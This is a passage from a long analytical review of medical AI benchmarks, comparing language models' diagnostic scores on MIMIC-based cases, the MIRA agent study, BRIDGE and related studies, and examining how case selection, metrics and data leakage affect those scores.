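The two medical models, Clinical Camel and Meditron, could not follow the instructions for requesting tests, so they took only the full-information version. Clinical Camel scored 73% on it, the highest of the five models. Meditron failed on cholecystitis because it mostly answered "gallstones", the usual cause, without mentioning inflammation.

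Four hospital doctors read the full information for 80 of the patients. Hager and colleagues mixed in 20 patients with other conditions so the doctors would be less likely to notice the same four diagnoses recurring. Three German doctors in training averaged 87.5%, and an American with 29 years' experience scored 92.5%. The models' averages on the same 80 patients were 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average. The doctors did not attempt the version that required requesting tests, so there are no doctors' scores to compare with the right-hand column.

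### Guidelines, order and quantity

Guidelines for all four conditions recommend a physical examination, preferably first. Llama 2 Chat requested one in 98% of cases, OASST in 88% and WizardLM in 64%. OASST requested pancreatic enzyme tests, the standard blood tests for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of patients with the disease. When the models diagnosed appendicitis in a patient whose doctors went on to remove the appendix, they nearly always recommended the operation too. But they rarely recommended bowel surgery for patients with diverticulitis whose colon had perforated.

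The models also struggled to interpret single test results. Hager and colleagues gave them each result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high. OASST recognized 77% of the high results and WizardLM 24%.

Presenting the same facts in a different order could change the diagnosis. Rearranging the examination, laboratory results and scans changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points, and the best order varied by disease. Extra information often lowered accuracy. Llama 2 Chat scored 21.6 points higher on pancreatitis with only the history and laboratory results than with all the information. A doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis before knowing what to show the model.

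These results are now dated, and the models probably struggled partly because they could handle only about 2,400 words at once, including the instructions. The longest case was more than three times that limit, so the software had to summarize or cut some records. The checks are still worth running on any new model, since they only require presenting the same case in several ways.

### MIRA

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues reported much better results on patients from the same database in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (June 2026). Their system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), is an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through software. It works in a sandbox, a copy of a hospital record system with no connection to real care.

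MIRA starts with only the main symptom. It interviews a simulated patient, played by a second language model that has the history from the real patient's record. It can then request an examination, choose among 246 individual blood tests, order scans, prescribe drugs, book operations and admit the patient. MIRA runs mainly on GPT-4o and uses o1-preview for planning, both OpenAI models from 2024.

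The 574 cases cover the four abdominal conditions plus pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the record in 88.9% of cases. It got 98.6% of the appendicitis cases right (146 of 148), but only 72.4% of the pneumonia cases and 77.6% of the urinary tract infections.

Two groups of German doctors also worked through 311 of the cases, using the same simulated patients and tests. The first group had four board-certified doctors. The second had six doctors, ranging from a new graduate to two specialists, to reflect the usual staffing of a German emergency department.

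| | MIRA | Four board-certified doctors | Six doctors of mixed experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 311 cases | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Pancreatitis (42 cases) | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |

MIRA's lead over both groups is statistically significant, but the test-ordering software may explain some of it. The doctors had to pick blood tests one at a time from a list of checkboxes, whereas in most hospitals a single order for a "liver panel" returns several results. Ferber and colleagues left such panels out to make the task harder for MIRA, but ticking dozens of boxes is tedious for a person and easy for a language model. MIRA requested about half of the blood tests that the real patients had received, compared with 28% for the board-certified doctors and 35% for the mixed group. The doctors may have missed some cases of pancreatitis because they never ticked the box for the right enzyme test.

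According to the *Peer Review File*, a referee found a clearer example in the version first submitted to the journal. MIRA had reproduced 94.6% of the patients' regular medicines, while the doctors had reproduced 5.1%. The doctors could write "Continue home meds", as they would on a ward, but the scoring counted this as no match.

The way the cases were chosen also makes the doctors' scores hard to interpret. Ferber and colleagues included a patient only if the emergency department's diagnosis agreed with the final one. The doctors who treated these patients had therefore reached the recorded diagnosis every time, while the board-certified German doctors in the simulation did so 78.1% of the time. The German doctors may have been less familiar with such patients, but it seems more likely that they lacked things the original doctors had, such as the sight of the patient and the freedom to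 order any test. MIRA did better than the German doctors in an environment designed for software, which doesn't show how they would compare at a bedside.

The same rule removed patients whom the emergency department had initially misdiagnosed, the group most in need of a second opinion. Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and excluded 26 that lacked essential information.

For patients with pancreatic cancer, MIRA could also read a summary of earlier scans and biopsies. Some of these patients had come in for a planned operation with the diagnosis already confirmed.

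Every patient in the main test had been sick enough to be admitted. To see whether MIRA would send anyone home, Ferber and colleagues constructed 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with 9 of the 42 who did not. Admitting too many patients is safer than admitting too few. But all 80 patients had one of the two diseases, so the experiment doesn't show what MIRA would do with a healthy person who has a cough.

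### Better models or a different test?

The best model of 2024 that requested its own tests scored 54.9%, and MIRA scored 88.9%. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on both sets of cases in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, which helps explain the difference. Some of them also worked on MIRA. Their version of the MIRA set has 551 cases covering seven diseases and leaves out pancreatic cancer.

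| System | MIMIC-CDM cases | MIRA cases |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (2024) | 54.9% | – |
| Gemma-3, earlier best open-weight result | 70.5% | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.7% |
| MIRA on GPT-4o, eight diseases | – | 88.9% |

Qwen-3.5 scored 29 points higher than OASST had on the same 2,400 patients, and six points higher on the MIRA cases than on the MIMIC-CDM cases. So most of the 34-point difference does not come from the choice of patients, though perhaps six points do.

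Better models don't explain all of the 29-point improvement, though. Zhang and colleagues used a newer agent design, in which the model talks to a simulated patient and has better tools. The two scores may also be different kinds of average. The 2024 figure gives each disease equal weight, and counting every patient equally would probably have raised it by several points because appendicitis was both the most common disease and the easiest to diagnose. Running Qwen-3.5 under the 2024 protocol, or Llama 2 inside the new agent, would separate the model's contribution from the software's. It is reasonable to attribute much of the improvement to better models, but we can't estimate their share until someone runs one of these tests.

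A good part of the models' improvement relative to doctors between 2024 and 2026 comes from a lower human score, though the patients were also different. In 2024, doctors who had all the information scored about 88% to 93%, and the models scored lower. In 2026, board-certified doctors who had to request the information scored 78.1%, while MIRA scored 87.8%, about the same as the German trainees in 2024.

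### One hospital and a short list of diseases

A score near 90% on these cases does not show that a model would be 90% accurate in an emergency department. MIMIC-IV's records come from one American teaching hospital and stop before the Covid-19 pandemic. One of MIRA's referees noted that few centers in the country perform as much pancreatic cancer surgery as this hospital. Each patient also had a single main diagnosis from a list of four or eight, whereas doctors work without such a list and may see an elderly patient with three problems at once.

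*Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on records from an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen. The study screened 199 consecutive patients treated between April 2025 and March 2026 and kept 184. Three senior specialists agreed on each reference diagnosis without seeing the models' answers. The models were given the record of each patient's whole stay with the stated diagnoses removed. GPT-5.1 put the right diagnosis first for 59.2% of the patients, and the other three models scored between 51.6% and 64.1%.

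GPT-5.2, which is closely related to GPT-5.1, scored 90.7% on the MIRA cases. The comparison is rough because the patients in Shenzhen were much sicker, and picking out one main diagnosis is harder when several organs are failing. Zheng and colleagues also excluded patients whose diagnosis remained in dispute. Even so, a gap of more than 30 points is a reason not to assume that a score on one hospital's selected cases will hold for another hospital's ordinary ones.

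### When the code is wrong

The reference diagnoses in both MIMIC test sets come from codes and discharge documents, and a code can be wrong even when the doctors were right. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose recorded diagnosis was diverticulitis. Their agent repeatedly answered epiploic appendagitis (inflammation of a small tag of fat on the outside of the bowel), and the radiologist's report gave the same diagnosis. ICD-9, the coding system in use at the time, had no code for this condition, so the hospital had used the nearest one, and the benchmark marked the agent's answer wrong.

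In another case, the recorded diagnosis was cholecystitis and the agent answered pancreatitis. The patient's pancreatic enzymes were very high, and the full record listed pancreatitis as a second diagnosis, but only one answer counted as correct.

To find out how common such cases are, doctors reviewed 181 of the MIRA cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent. In 4.4% of these cases, they judged the agent's diagnosis valid even though it disagreed with the record. Overall, they accepted about 86% of the agent's diagnoses. Faulty labels therefore lowered the agent's score somewhat, but it would not have been nearly perfect even with correct labels.

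Another difficulty is that a discharge diagnosis may depend on results that arrived days later, whereas MIRA gets only the first 24 hours of laboratory results. Ferber and colleagues had a board-certified physician check 90 randomly chosen cases against the information MIRA could obtain, and the physician confirmed the diagnosis in all of them. This is good evidence that the cases could be solved, but it also reflects how carefully the researchers had selected them.

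### What a doctor's orders reveal

Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so the presence of a test in a record can be informative even without its result. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (BMJ, 2018), Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber measured how much the orders alone could reveal about a patient. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study what predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

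For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where the comparison was possible (68%), the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did. For example, a blood test in the middle of the night usually means that someone was worried.

In MIMIC-CDM, too, the availability of a test result can give a model a hint about the diagnosis. For example, only 227 MRI scans of the bile ducts exist for the 2,400 patients. If a model requests one and a report comes back, the hospital's doctors probably suspected a blocked duct, so the model has a hint before it reads the report. If the scan is unavailable, that is a hint too. Microsoft's Gatekeeper avoids such hints by inventing the missing results. Hager and colleagues chose to refuse the request, and argue that a useful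 system should be able to manage when a test is unavailable. This is true, but a test is missing from a record because a doctor thought it unnecessary, whereas in a working hospital it can be unavailable because the scanner is busy.

Nobody has measured how much these hints help a language model on the MIMIC cases, but one experiment by Zhang and colleagues is suggestive. They withheld the real history from the simulated patient, which could then make up symptoms, and the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The agent still diagnosed most patients correctly despite the unreliable history, so the examination and test results must provide much of the information it needs. To isolate the effect of the orders, researchers could show a model the list of tests each patient received, without the results, and see how often it names the disease.

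### Blanks in the record

When a record doesn't mention a fever, the patient may not have had one, nobody may have taken a temperature, or a nurse may have taken it but nobody copied it into the note. A model that treats every unrecorded finding as absent will rule out diseases because of gaps in the record.

If MIRA asks a simulated patient about something the history leaves out, such as vomiting, the patient has to answer that they don't know, whereas a real patient usually would know. MIRA can therefore ask a good question and get no information from it, so the test cannot fully reward good history-taking.

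The history also comes from the discharge summary, so, like a case report, it may dwell on the details that turned out to matter. The treating doctors' conclusions can remain in the notes too, which is a bigger problem when models read the notes in full.

Removing incomplete cases solves the scoring problem but makes the test less realistic. Some of the pneumonia patients Ferber and colleagues excluded had no chest scan on file. The researchers suggest that patients transferred from another hospital may have brought their X-ray reports on paper. Doctors could read those reports, but a model working from the electronic record could not, and the same information would be missing in real use.

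In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a patient had a urinary infection but no urine test on file, and the agent gave different diagnoses when it ran the case several times. Across all 551 cases, agreement between five runs was the best sign that an answer was right. In the half of cases where its answers agreed most closely, the agent was correct 98.9% of the time. It still made three errors in that half, so consistent answers can be wrong, but a hospital could at least send the inconsistent ones to a doctor.

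### Have the models seen MIMIC?

Access to MIMIC-IV requires registering and signing an agreement, which a web crawler cannot do, so Ferber and colleagues consider it unlikely that the records were in the training data. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training sources, so they suggest treating MIRA's score as a possible upper limit.

If text from these records did enter a model's training data, it more likely got there through people. Researchers have handled thousands of sentences from the records, and Hager and colleagues worried that someone unaware of the rules might have pasted some into ChatGPT, whose developer trained it partly on user conversations. They give this as a second reason for avoiding the commercial models.

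Researchers also keep reusing the same database. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned MIMIC-IV records into 324 conversations between a doctor, a patient and an AI assistant, and the large benchmark collections MedHELM and BRIDGE include tasks drawn from MIMIC data. Each reuse creates new text derived from the same patients' records, which models could memorize. It also gives developers another chance to tune their systems to one hospital's practices, which can raise scores even if no model has memorized a record. New records from elsewhere, like those from Shenzhen, guard against both problems.

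### More questions, or invented patients

Two recent benchmarks address these limits in different ways. EHRBench uses nearly a million automatically built questions, which almost eliminates random error. A score of 88.9% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way on 574 cases, but the margin would be less than a tenth of a point on a million independent questions.

But a larger question set does not correct an error that the building process repeats. If a program takes its answers from diagnosis codes, the answer will be wrong every time a condition without its own code appears. Questions about the same patient are also not independent. A doctor spending one minute per question would need about eight working years to check the whole set, so its quality depends on the program and on whatever sample people have read.

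*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 visits in total. Each visit comes from a question written in the style of the medical licensing exam. Park and colleagues avoid real charts because privacy rules prevent researchers from sharing them openly and because, they argue, nobody can tell whether the model or the chart is wrong when the two disagree.

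A language model, Kimi 2.5, extracts the diagnoses and findings from each question, and a program matches them to standard medical codes. Another program groups questions about people of the same sex and similar age who share a diagnosis. One invented patient combines three men, aged 52, 58 and 58, each from a different question. He has a burst appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later, and respiratory failure eight months after that. Kimi 2.5 writes the story that joins the visits, but the correct answers are fixed before it starts.

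The best of ten models, a version of Kimi 2.5, scored 0.73 out of 1 at reconstructing a patient's list of diagnoses. It scored only 0.03 higher than GPT 5.3, and it may have had an advantage because it had extracted the facts on which the answers depend. Seven doctors tested on 13 of the patients averaged 0.66, and the best of them scored 0.89.

Park and colleagues tested whether the invented charts were convincing by showing ten physicians five of them and five real charts from MIMIC-IV. The physicians correctly labeled 53% of the charts as real or invented, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

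This test was small, with a confidence interval from 43% to 63%, and covered only five of the 1,268 patients. A program had also put the real charts into Synthetic Hospital's format, spelled out abbreviated laboratory panels, shortened the scan reports to their conclusions and removed the doctors' assessment and plan. This editing was reasonable, since the layout alone would otherwise have revealed which charts were real, and it left the wording of the notes unchanged. But it means the physicians failed to distinguish invented charts from real charts that had been edited to resemble them.

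The result shows that the invented charts, in this format, contain no obvious absurdities that would give them away, so a model is unlikely to fail on them merely because they are strange. They may still be easier than real charts, because Park and colleagues did not set out to simulate missing entries, contradictions or documentation errors, which are much of what makes a real record hard to use. A chart without these faults can look believable, especially to a reader who can't know what was left out. The mix of diseases also doesn't match any hospital's, because it comes from exam questions.

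A different experiment could test whether scores on Synthetic Hospital predict scores on real charts. Park and colleagues have already built most of what it needs, since their program can convert MIMIC-IV patients to the same format. Running the ten models on a few hundred converted patients with similar diagnoses would show whether the same models score highest and how many points they lose when the chart has gaps.

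## The same models scored on exams and on clinical records

A hospital choosing a language model can usually find the model's exam score, but rarely a score on records like the hospital's own. The exam score is a useful substitute only if models that do better on exams also do better on records. The most widely reported comparison of the two comes from BRIDGE, a benchmark built by researchers at Mass General Brigham. It compares a score of about 92 on medical exams with 44.8 on text from real clinical practice.

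### What BRIDGE contains

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on the same 87 tasks, drawn from 59 existing collections of clinical text. Of the tasks, 35 are in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish, and the other 22 in Japanese, German, Russian, French, Norwegian or Portuguese.

The text comes from health-record notes or case reports in 68 tasks, and from online consultations between patients and doctors in the other 19. So the text is real, but much of it does not come from health records. In one Spanish task, for instance, the model assigns diagnosis codes to case reports.

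Few of the tasks resemble an exam question. The table gives the scores of DeepSeek-R1, one of the three best models when the prompt contained instructions but no worked examples.

| Type of task | What the model has to do | Main measure | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Decide whether one statement follows from another | Share correct | 87.6 |
| Classification | Pick a label, such as a diagnosis | Share correct | 68.4 |
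| Finding terms | Mark every symptom, drug or test in a note | F1 | 46.2 |
| Similarity | Rate how alike two passages are | Share correct | 35.9 |
| Summarization | Condense a note | Word overlap | 33.8 |
| Finding events | Mark terms along with details such as timing or severity | F1 | 30.6 |
| Question answering | Reply to a health question | Word overlap | 16.1 |
| Coding | Assign standard medical codes | Share correct or F1 | 9.9 |

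F1 combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the model found. When a task also asks for details, an item with a wrong detail gets no credit.

### Where 92 and 44.8 come from

Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) attributes the scores of 92 and 44.8 to a single top model and concludes that it handled fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks. In the preprint, the 92 is DeepSeek-R1's score from a separate study that used licensing exam questions. On BRIDGE, DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8.

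The 44.8 is the average of 87 scores on several different scales, not the share of tasks that a model can do. Misreading it that way is a larger mistake than mixing up two models that are 0.6 points apart, which does little harm. Three of the tasks show how much the scales differ.

One task uses the patients with abdominal pain from MIMIC-CDM. The model reads the history, examination and scan reports, then picks one of four diagnoses. This format is close to MedQA's, and random guessing scores 25% on both. But appendicitis was the most common of the four diagnoses, so a model that always chose it would score about 40%.

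In another task, the model uses information from a patient's admission to predict how long the patient will stay in hospital: under three days, three to seven days, one to two weeks, or longer. Random guessing would again score 25%, but no doctor could come close to 100%, because the answer depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

A third task asks for a short summary of a hospital stay. Its main measure, ROUGE, checks how many of the words, word pairs and word sequences in a reference summary also appear in the model's version. Suppose the reference reads "Pneumonia treated with ceftriaxone. Discharged home on day four." Here is how two invented summaries would do, counting the share of the reference that each one recovers:

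| Model's summary | Score |
|---|---|
| "IV ceftriaxone for a lung infection; went home after four days." | 22% |
| "Pneumonia treated with vancomycin. Discharged home on day nine." | 73% |

The higher-scoring summary has the wrong drug and length of stay. The effect is smaller in longer texts, but a careful doctor who wrote a new summary would still score far below 100%.

The question-answering scores suggest that grading answers by the words they share with doctors' answers is a serious problem in practice. Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 16.4 with its reasoning mode off. DeepSeek-R1, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, scored 16.1. The model gpt-oss-120b had the best classification score of all 95 models (70.9) but scored only 8.0 on question answering. This is probably because its answers share fewer words with the ones the doctors wrote,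 not because it understands patients' questions less well than Qwen3-0.6B.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging different measures can cause inconsistencies, and they also report scores for each type of task on their leaderboard. They still describe the contrast between 92 and 44.2 as stark and sobering. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 75.5 on the tasks they group under diagnosis and prognosis, the closest to exam questions. That reduces the gap from 48 points to about 17, but the two scores still come from different questions with different chance levels.

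Some of the low scores also reflect unfamiliar annotation rules rather than difficulty with the text. When Wu and colleagues added five solved examples to the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Examples can show whether the annotators counted "no fever" as a symptom, which can't be worked out from medical knowledge alone. Coding scores stayed at around 15% even with examples, so the models do seem weak at coding, although a human coder would normally look the codes up.

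Leakage could also widen the gap by raising exam scores more than scores on clinical notes. Wu and colleagues checked the clinical texts by giving models the start of each one and asking for the next five tokens. Most of the collections appeared free of leakage, but this check, like similar checks on exam questions and case reports, detects only memorized wording.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

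BRIDGE includes one well-controlled comparison, but it is between languages, rather than between exams and clinical records. In MedNLI, an English task, the model decides whether a statement follows from a sentence in a clinical note. RuMedNLI is a full Russian translation of MedNLI. Every model scored higher on the English version. The patients, questions and scoring rule are the same, so the translation is the obvious explanation.

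To compare exams and records with the same design, researchers could write exam-style vignettes about the four abdominal conditions in MIMIC-CDM, offer the same four options, and match the vignettes to real patients by age, sex and severity. Any drop in a model's score from the vignettes to the records would then come mostly from how the cases are written. BRIDGE can't provide this comparison because it contains no exam questions.

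The scores offer some indirect evidence on whether medical training carries over to clinical text. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.0, while UltraMedical, a version of the same model adapted for medicine, scored 20.2. Wu and colleagues suggest that some medical models are trained too heavily on medical question sets. But UltraMedical also failed more often to produce an answer in the required format, so formatting failures account for part of its lower score. Google's MedGemma scored 40.8, against 39.9 for the general model of the same size, a difference that could be due to chance.

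*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines exams and records in one English-language collection. Wu and colleagues count 35 tasks in it, of which 12 use health records. Its other sources include medical exams and the research literature. Researchers can therefore run the same models on both kinds of material with the same software. But a single average over all 35 tasks would hide any difference between exam and record scores, and separate averages would still compare different tasks. Alaa and colleagues argue, in discussing MedHELM, that a benchmark with real data still needs evidence of construct validity.

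### A correlation from 168 studies

A hospital may only need to know that the model with the better exam score will also do better on the ward, not how many points it loses on records. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) tested whether this holds by collecting other researchers' results.

They searched for papers published between January 2023 and January 2025 that compared at least three language models on a clinical task. They screened the papers with help from a language model and extracted the data by hand. The final set covered 168 studies, 195 tasks and 85 models. They then looked up the models' published scores on nine medical question sets, including MedQA, and on six general tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming.

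More than 40% of those benchmark scores were missing because nobody had published them. Kim and Yoon estimated the missing ones from each model's other scores. For example, if a model had scores on similar question sets but not on MedQA, a program predicted its MedQA score from the scores of models that had both. To check the method, they hid 10% of the known scores and predicted them. On the medical question sets, the predictions were off by about two points on average.

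That is reassuring, but the test used only published scores. Developers may be less likely to publish poor results, so the unpublished scores may be lower than the program predicts. Kim and Yoon assume that the known data account for any such pattern, which is hard to verify.

For each clinical task, they compared the models' order on the task with their order on the benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

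ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kim and Yoon then averaged the results, giving larger evaluations more weight.

MedQA had the highest average correlation, at 0.59. A typical task had only three or four models, so each correlation is coarse. With three models and no ties, swapping the top two in an otherwise correct ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.59 therefore means that MedQA scores usually put the models in roughly the right order, often with one neighboring pair swapped.

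GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, predicted clinical performance almost as well (0.54) as the medical licensing exam did, and HumanEval, a programming test, reached 0.52. Both were better predictors than PubMedQA (0.39), which asks about medical research abstracts, and a set of anatomy questions (0.30). This suggests that the licensing exam probably measures mostly general ability. Large new models beat small old ones at nearly everything, but exam scores that reflect this difference won't help a hospital choose between two leading models with similar general ability.

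Kim and Yoon describe their clinical data as coming from real-world settings, but most of it resembles an exam.

| Material in the clinical evaluation | Share of evaluations | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 16% | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 23% | 0.66 |
| Frequently asked questions | 11% | 0.58 |
| Vignettes | 39% | 0.54 |
| Everything else | 12% | 0.36 |

Hospital records would make up only an eighth of the evaluations even if everything in the last row came from them. The correlation is highest where the clinical task is another exam and lowest in the row that could contain records. It also varies by task. MedQA scores predicted performance fairly well on diagnosis and clinical knowledge (0.70 for each), but not on extracting information from clinical text (0.28), which many of BRIDGE's tasks require. The 0.28 is based on 13 tasks with a few models each, so the true correlation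 could easily be noticeably higher or lower.

Another result is a reason for caution about the data as a whole. Kim and Yoon used all the evaluations to estimate each model's overall clinical performance, adjusting for the type of task. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 scored higher than GPT-4o, and Claude 1.1 scored far higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is more likely to be because different studies tested different models on tasks of unequal difficulty, which the adjustment did not fully correct for, than because newer models were worse. The finding that GPT-4 matched or exceeded doctors "in real-world clinical settings" depends on the same estimates.

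Alaa and colleagues' experiment with hospital notes found almost no such link. Leaving out GPT-4, which often failed to answer, raises the rank correlation in their table only to about 0.1. But the remaining six models all scored between 49% and 75% on MedQA, and several were from the Llama family. A correlation is usually weaker among similar models, just as height predicts basketball skill less well within a professional team than in a school. The two studies are compatible if exam scores distinguish strong models from weak ones but are a poor guide to how similar models rank.

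### Published and hospital cases in one test set

Giving the same models published and hospital cases under one protocol measures the effect of the source more directly. RheumBench, a benchmark for diseases of the joints and immune system, contains both. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) describes its 70 diagnostic cases, of which 60 are published case reports covering rare diseases and important alternative diagnoses, and 10 are de-identified patient cases from University Hospital Hamburg. Two rheumatologists checked that every case was complete and its reference diagnosis plausible.

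The benchmark includes ten hospital cases to reduce the risk of leakage, but ten is too few to compare with the 60 published cases. Suppose a model diagnosed 48 of the published cases and eight of the hospital cases, or 80% of each. The 95% confidence interval would be about 68% to 89% for the published cases and 44% to 97% for the hospital cases. Researchers could easily miss a true drop of 25 points. To reliably detect a drop from 80% to 70%, they would need about 300 cases of each kind.

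The published and hospital cases would also need to have a similar mix of diseases. If the published cases were mostly rare disorders and the hospital cases mostly ordinary rheumatoid arthritis, the model might do better on the hospital cases even if records were harder to read. A better score on the published cases would be just as hard to interpret. Kremer and colleagues' rheumatology test, with its ten hospital-based cases, has the same limits.

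*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* also shows how much the answer format affects scores on the same patients. It turned the 70 cases into multiple-choice questions, using diagnoses that language models had suggested in earlier tests. For 18 cases, none of those diagnoses was correct. The main version leaves these cases without a correct option, so no model can score above 74%. Another version gives every case a correct option, which raises the maximum to 100%.

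### Looking ready and being useful

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue that the data, tasks and metrics used in medical evaluations can each make a model look more ready for use with patients than it is. The evidence on exams and clinical records includes examples of all three.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports stress tests in which models relied on superficial patterns, such as the position of the answer options. Small changes to the input could make their behavior inconsistent.

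Exams cover only part of a doctor's work. Alaa and colleagues sorted MedQA questions and hospital notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA is weighted heavily toward diagnosis over treatment. A model could therefore score well on MedQA and still make poor treatment decisions, because few of the questions test them.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) shows how much the choice of metric can change a score. It tested 31 models on 333 simulated patients and found diagnostic accuracy of up to 90.7%. Its stricter score requires the right diagnosis, every necessary clinical action and every question that the clinicians who wrote the case considered essential. The best model achieved that in only 29.4% of cases. This 61-point gap is larger than the one between 92 and 44.8, even though the patients were the same for both scores.

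The strict score, like the all-or-nothing rule for the MSD Manual vignettes, gives zero for a harmless omission as well as a dangerous one. BRIDGE's word-overlap scores can also be low for a sound answer. Metrics can therefore also make a model look less ready for clinical use than it is.

The main defense of benchmarks is that the alternatives are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes benchmarks as low-cost, repeatable evidence about specific abilities within a limited scope, which can reveal failures early and track progress. Wu and colleagues add that clinical trials cannot cover every possible use. They present BRIDGE, which covers 95 models, as a way to narrow down the candidates before a hospital pays for a closer evaluation.

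This is a good argument for using cheap tests to discard weak models, but a much weaker one for using them to choose the best one. Kim and Yoon's correlations support the first use, as does the spread of BRIDGE scores, which ran from about 8 to 44.8 without examples in the prompt. But BRIDGE's top three models are within 0.6 points of each other, with overlapping confidence intervals, and adding five examples to the prompt moves Gemini 1.5 Pro from fifth place to first. The best model at classification, gpt-oss-120b, ranks 37th overall, so a hospital that wants to sort referrals would do better to look at the classification scores than at the overall ranking, and then test a few of the best models on its own referrals.

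Alaa and colleagues propose a way to make such local tests useful to everyone. Hospitals would test models on both public benchmarks and their own records, then publish only how well each benchmark predicted performance on the records. A leaderboard would then rank the benchmarks. Hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a similar case and include enough models of similar strength. Otherwise, a test of school arithmetic might rank near the top.

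## One model on published cases and on emergency patients: the Harvard and Beth Israel study

RheumBench had too few hospital patients to compare with its published cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a comparison, with five experiments on written cases and a sixth on the records of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The team, mostly doctors and computer scientists in Boston and at Stanford, revised the preprint in 2025 and published it under a different title in *Science* on April 30, 2026.

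All six tested OpenAI's first reasoning model. The researchers gave the written cases to o1-preview, an early version from September 2024, and the emergency records to the finished o1, from that December. Newer models had surpassed both by the time the article appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The design is still worth studying closely because later studies will probably copy it.

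### Five experiments on written cases

In the largest of the five, o1-preview read all 143 diagnostic clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2021 to September 2024. Microsoft's SDBench uses cases from the same series, but here o1-preview did not have to ask for the findings. Two physicians graded its lists of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5 on the Bond score, where 5 means the list includes the exact diagnosis. They agreed on 120 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The list included the correct diagnosis in 112 of the 143 cases (78.3%, 95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%).

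The result depends heavily on what counts as success. The first diagnosis on o1-preview's list was correct in only 52% of cases. Counting near-misses raises the figure to almost 98%, according to Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (2026). On the 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted in an earlier study, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or something very close 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

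Three of the other experiments were much smaller.

| Written cases | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 virtual patients from a teaching program, in four stages each | Write-ups of reasoning with a perfect score | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| 5 vignettes about managing a patient | Median share of points | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic vignettes | Median share of points | 97% | 92% | 74% |

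The 89% comes from the *Science* version; the preprint had 86%.

In the fifth experiment, o1-preview read five primary care vignettes and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Brodeur and colleagues compared its estimates with those of 553 practitioners and with ranges from the research literature. For a patient with a positive cardiac stress test, the literature range for the probability of disease was 2% to 11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9%, and the practitioners' was 70%. But for a patient with a positive urine test, the probability of an infection was at most 8.3% in the literature, while the model's estimate was 90%, further off than the practitioners' 80%. In a clinic, an error like that would lead to a lot of unnecessary antibiotics.

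### Doctors from earlier studies

The doctors' scores in the table come from earlier studies. Those on the management vignettes, for example, are from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with 92 doctors that ran from November 2023 to April 2024. The 553 practitioners also answered their questions years earlier.

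Reusing old scores saves a lot of work and is a reasonable first comparison because the cases are the same. But the new graders marked only the model's answers, so they could hardly have been blind to the source, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than the earlier graders.

Another problem with the 55-point lead on the management vignettes is that the scoring rewards long answers, according to allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter to *Science*. One question, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A doctor who orders only the few tests that matter most will score below a model that lists everything.

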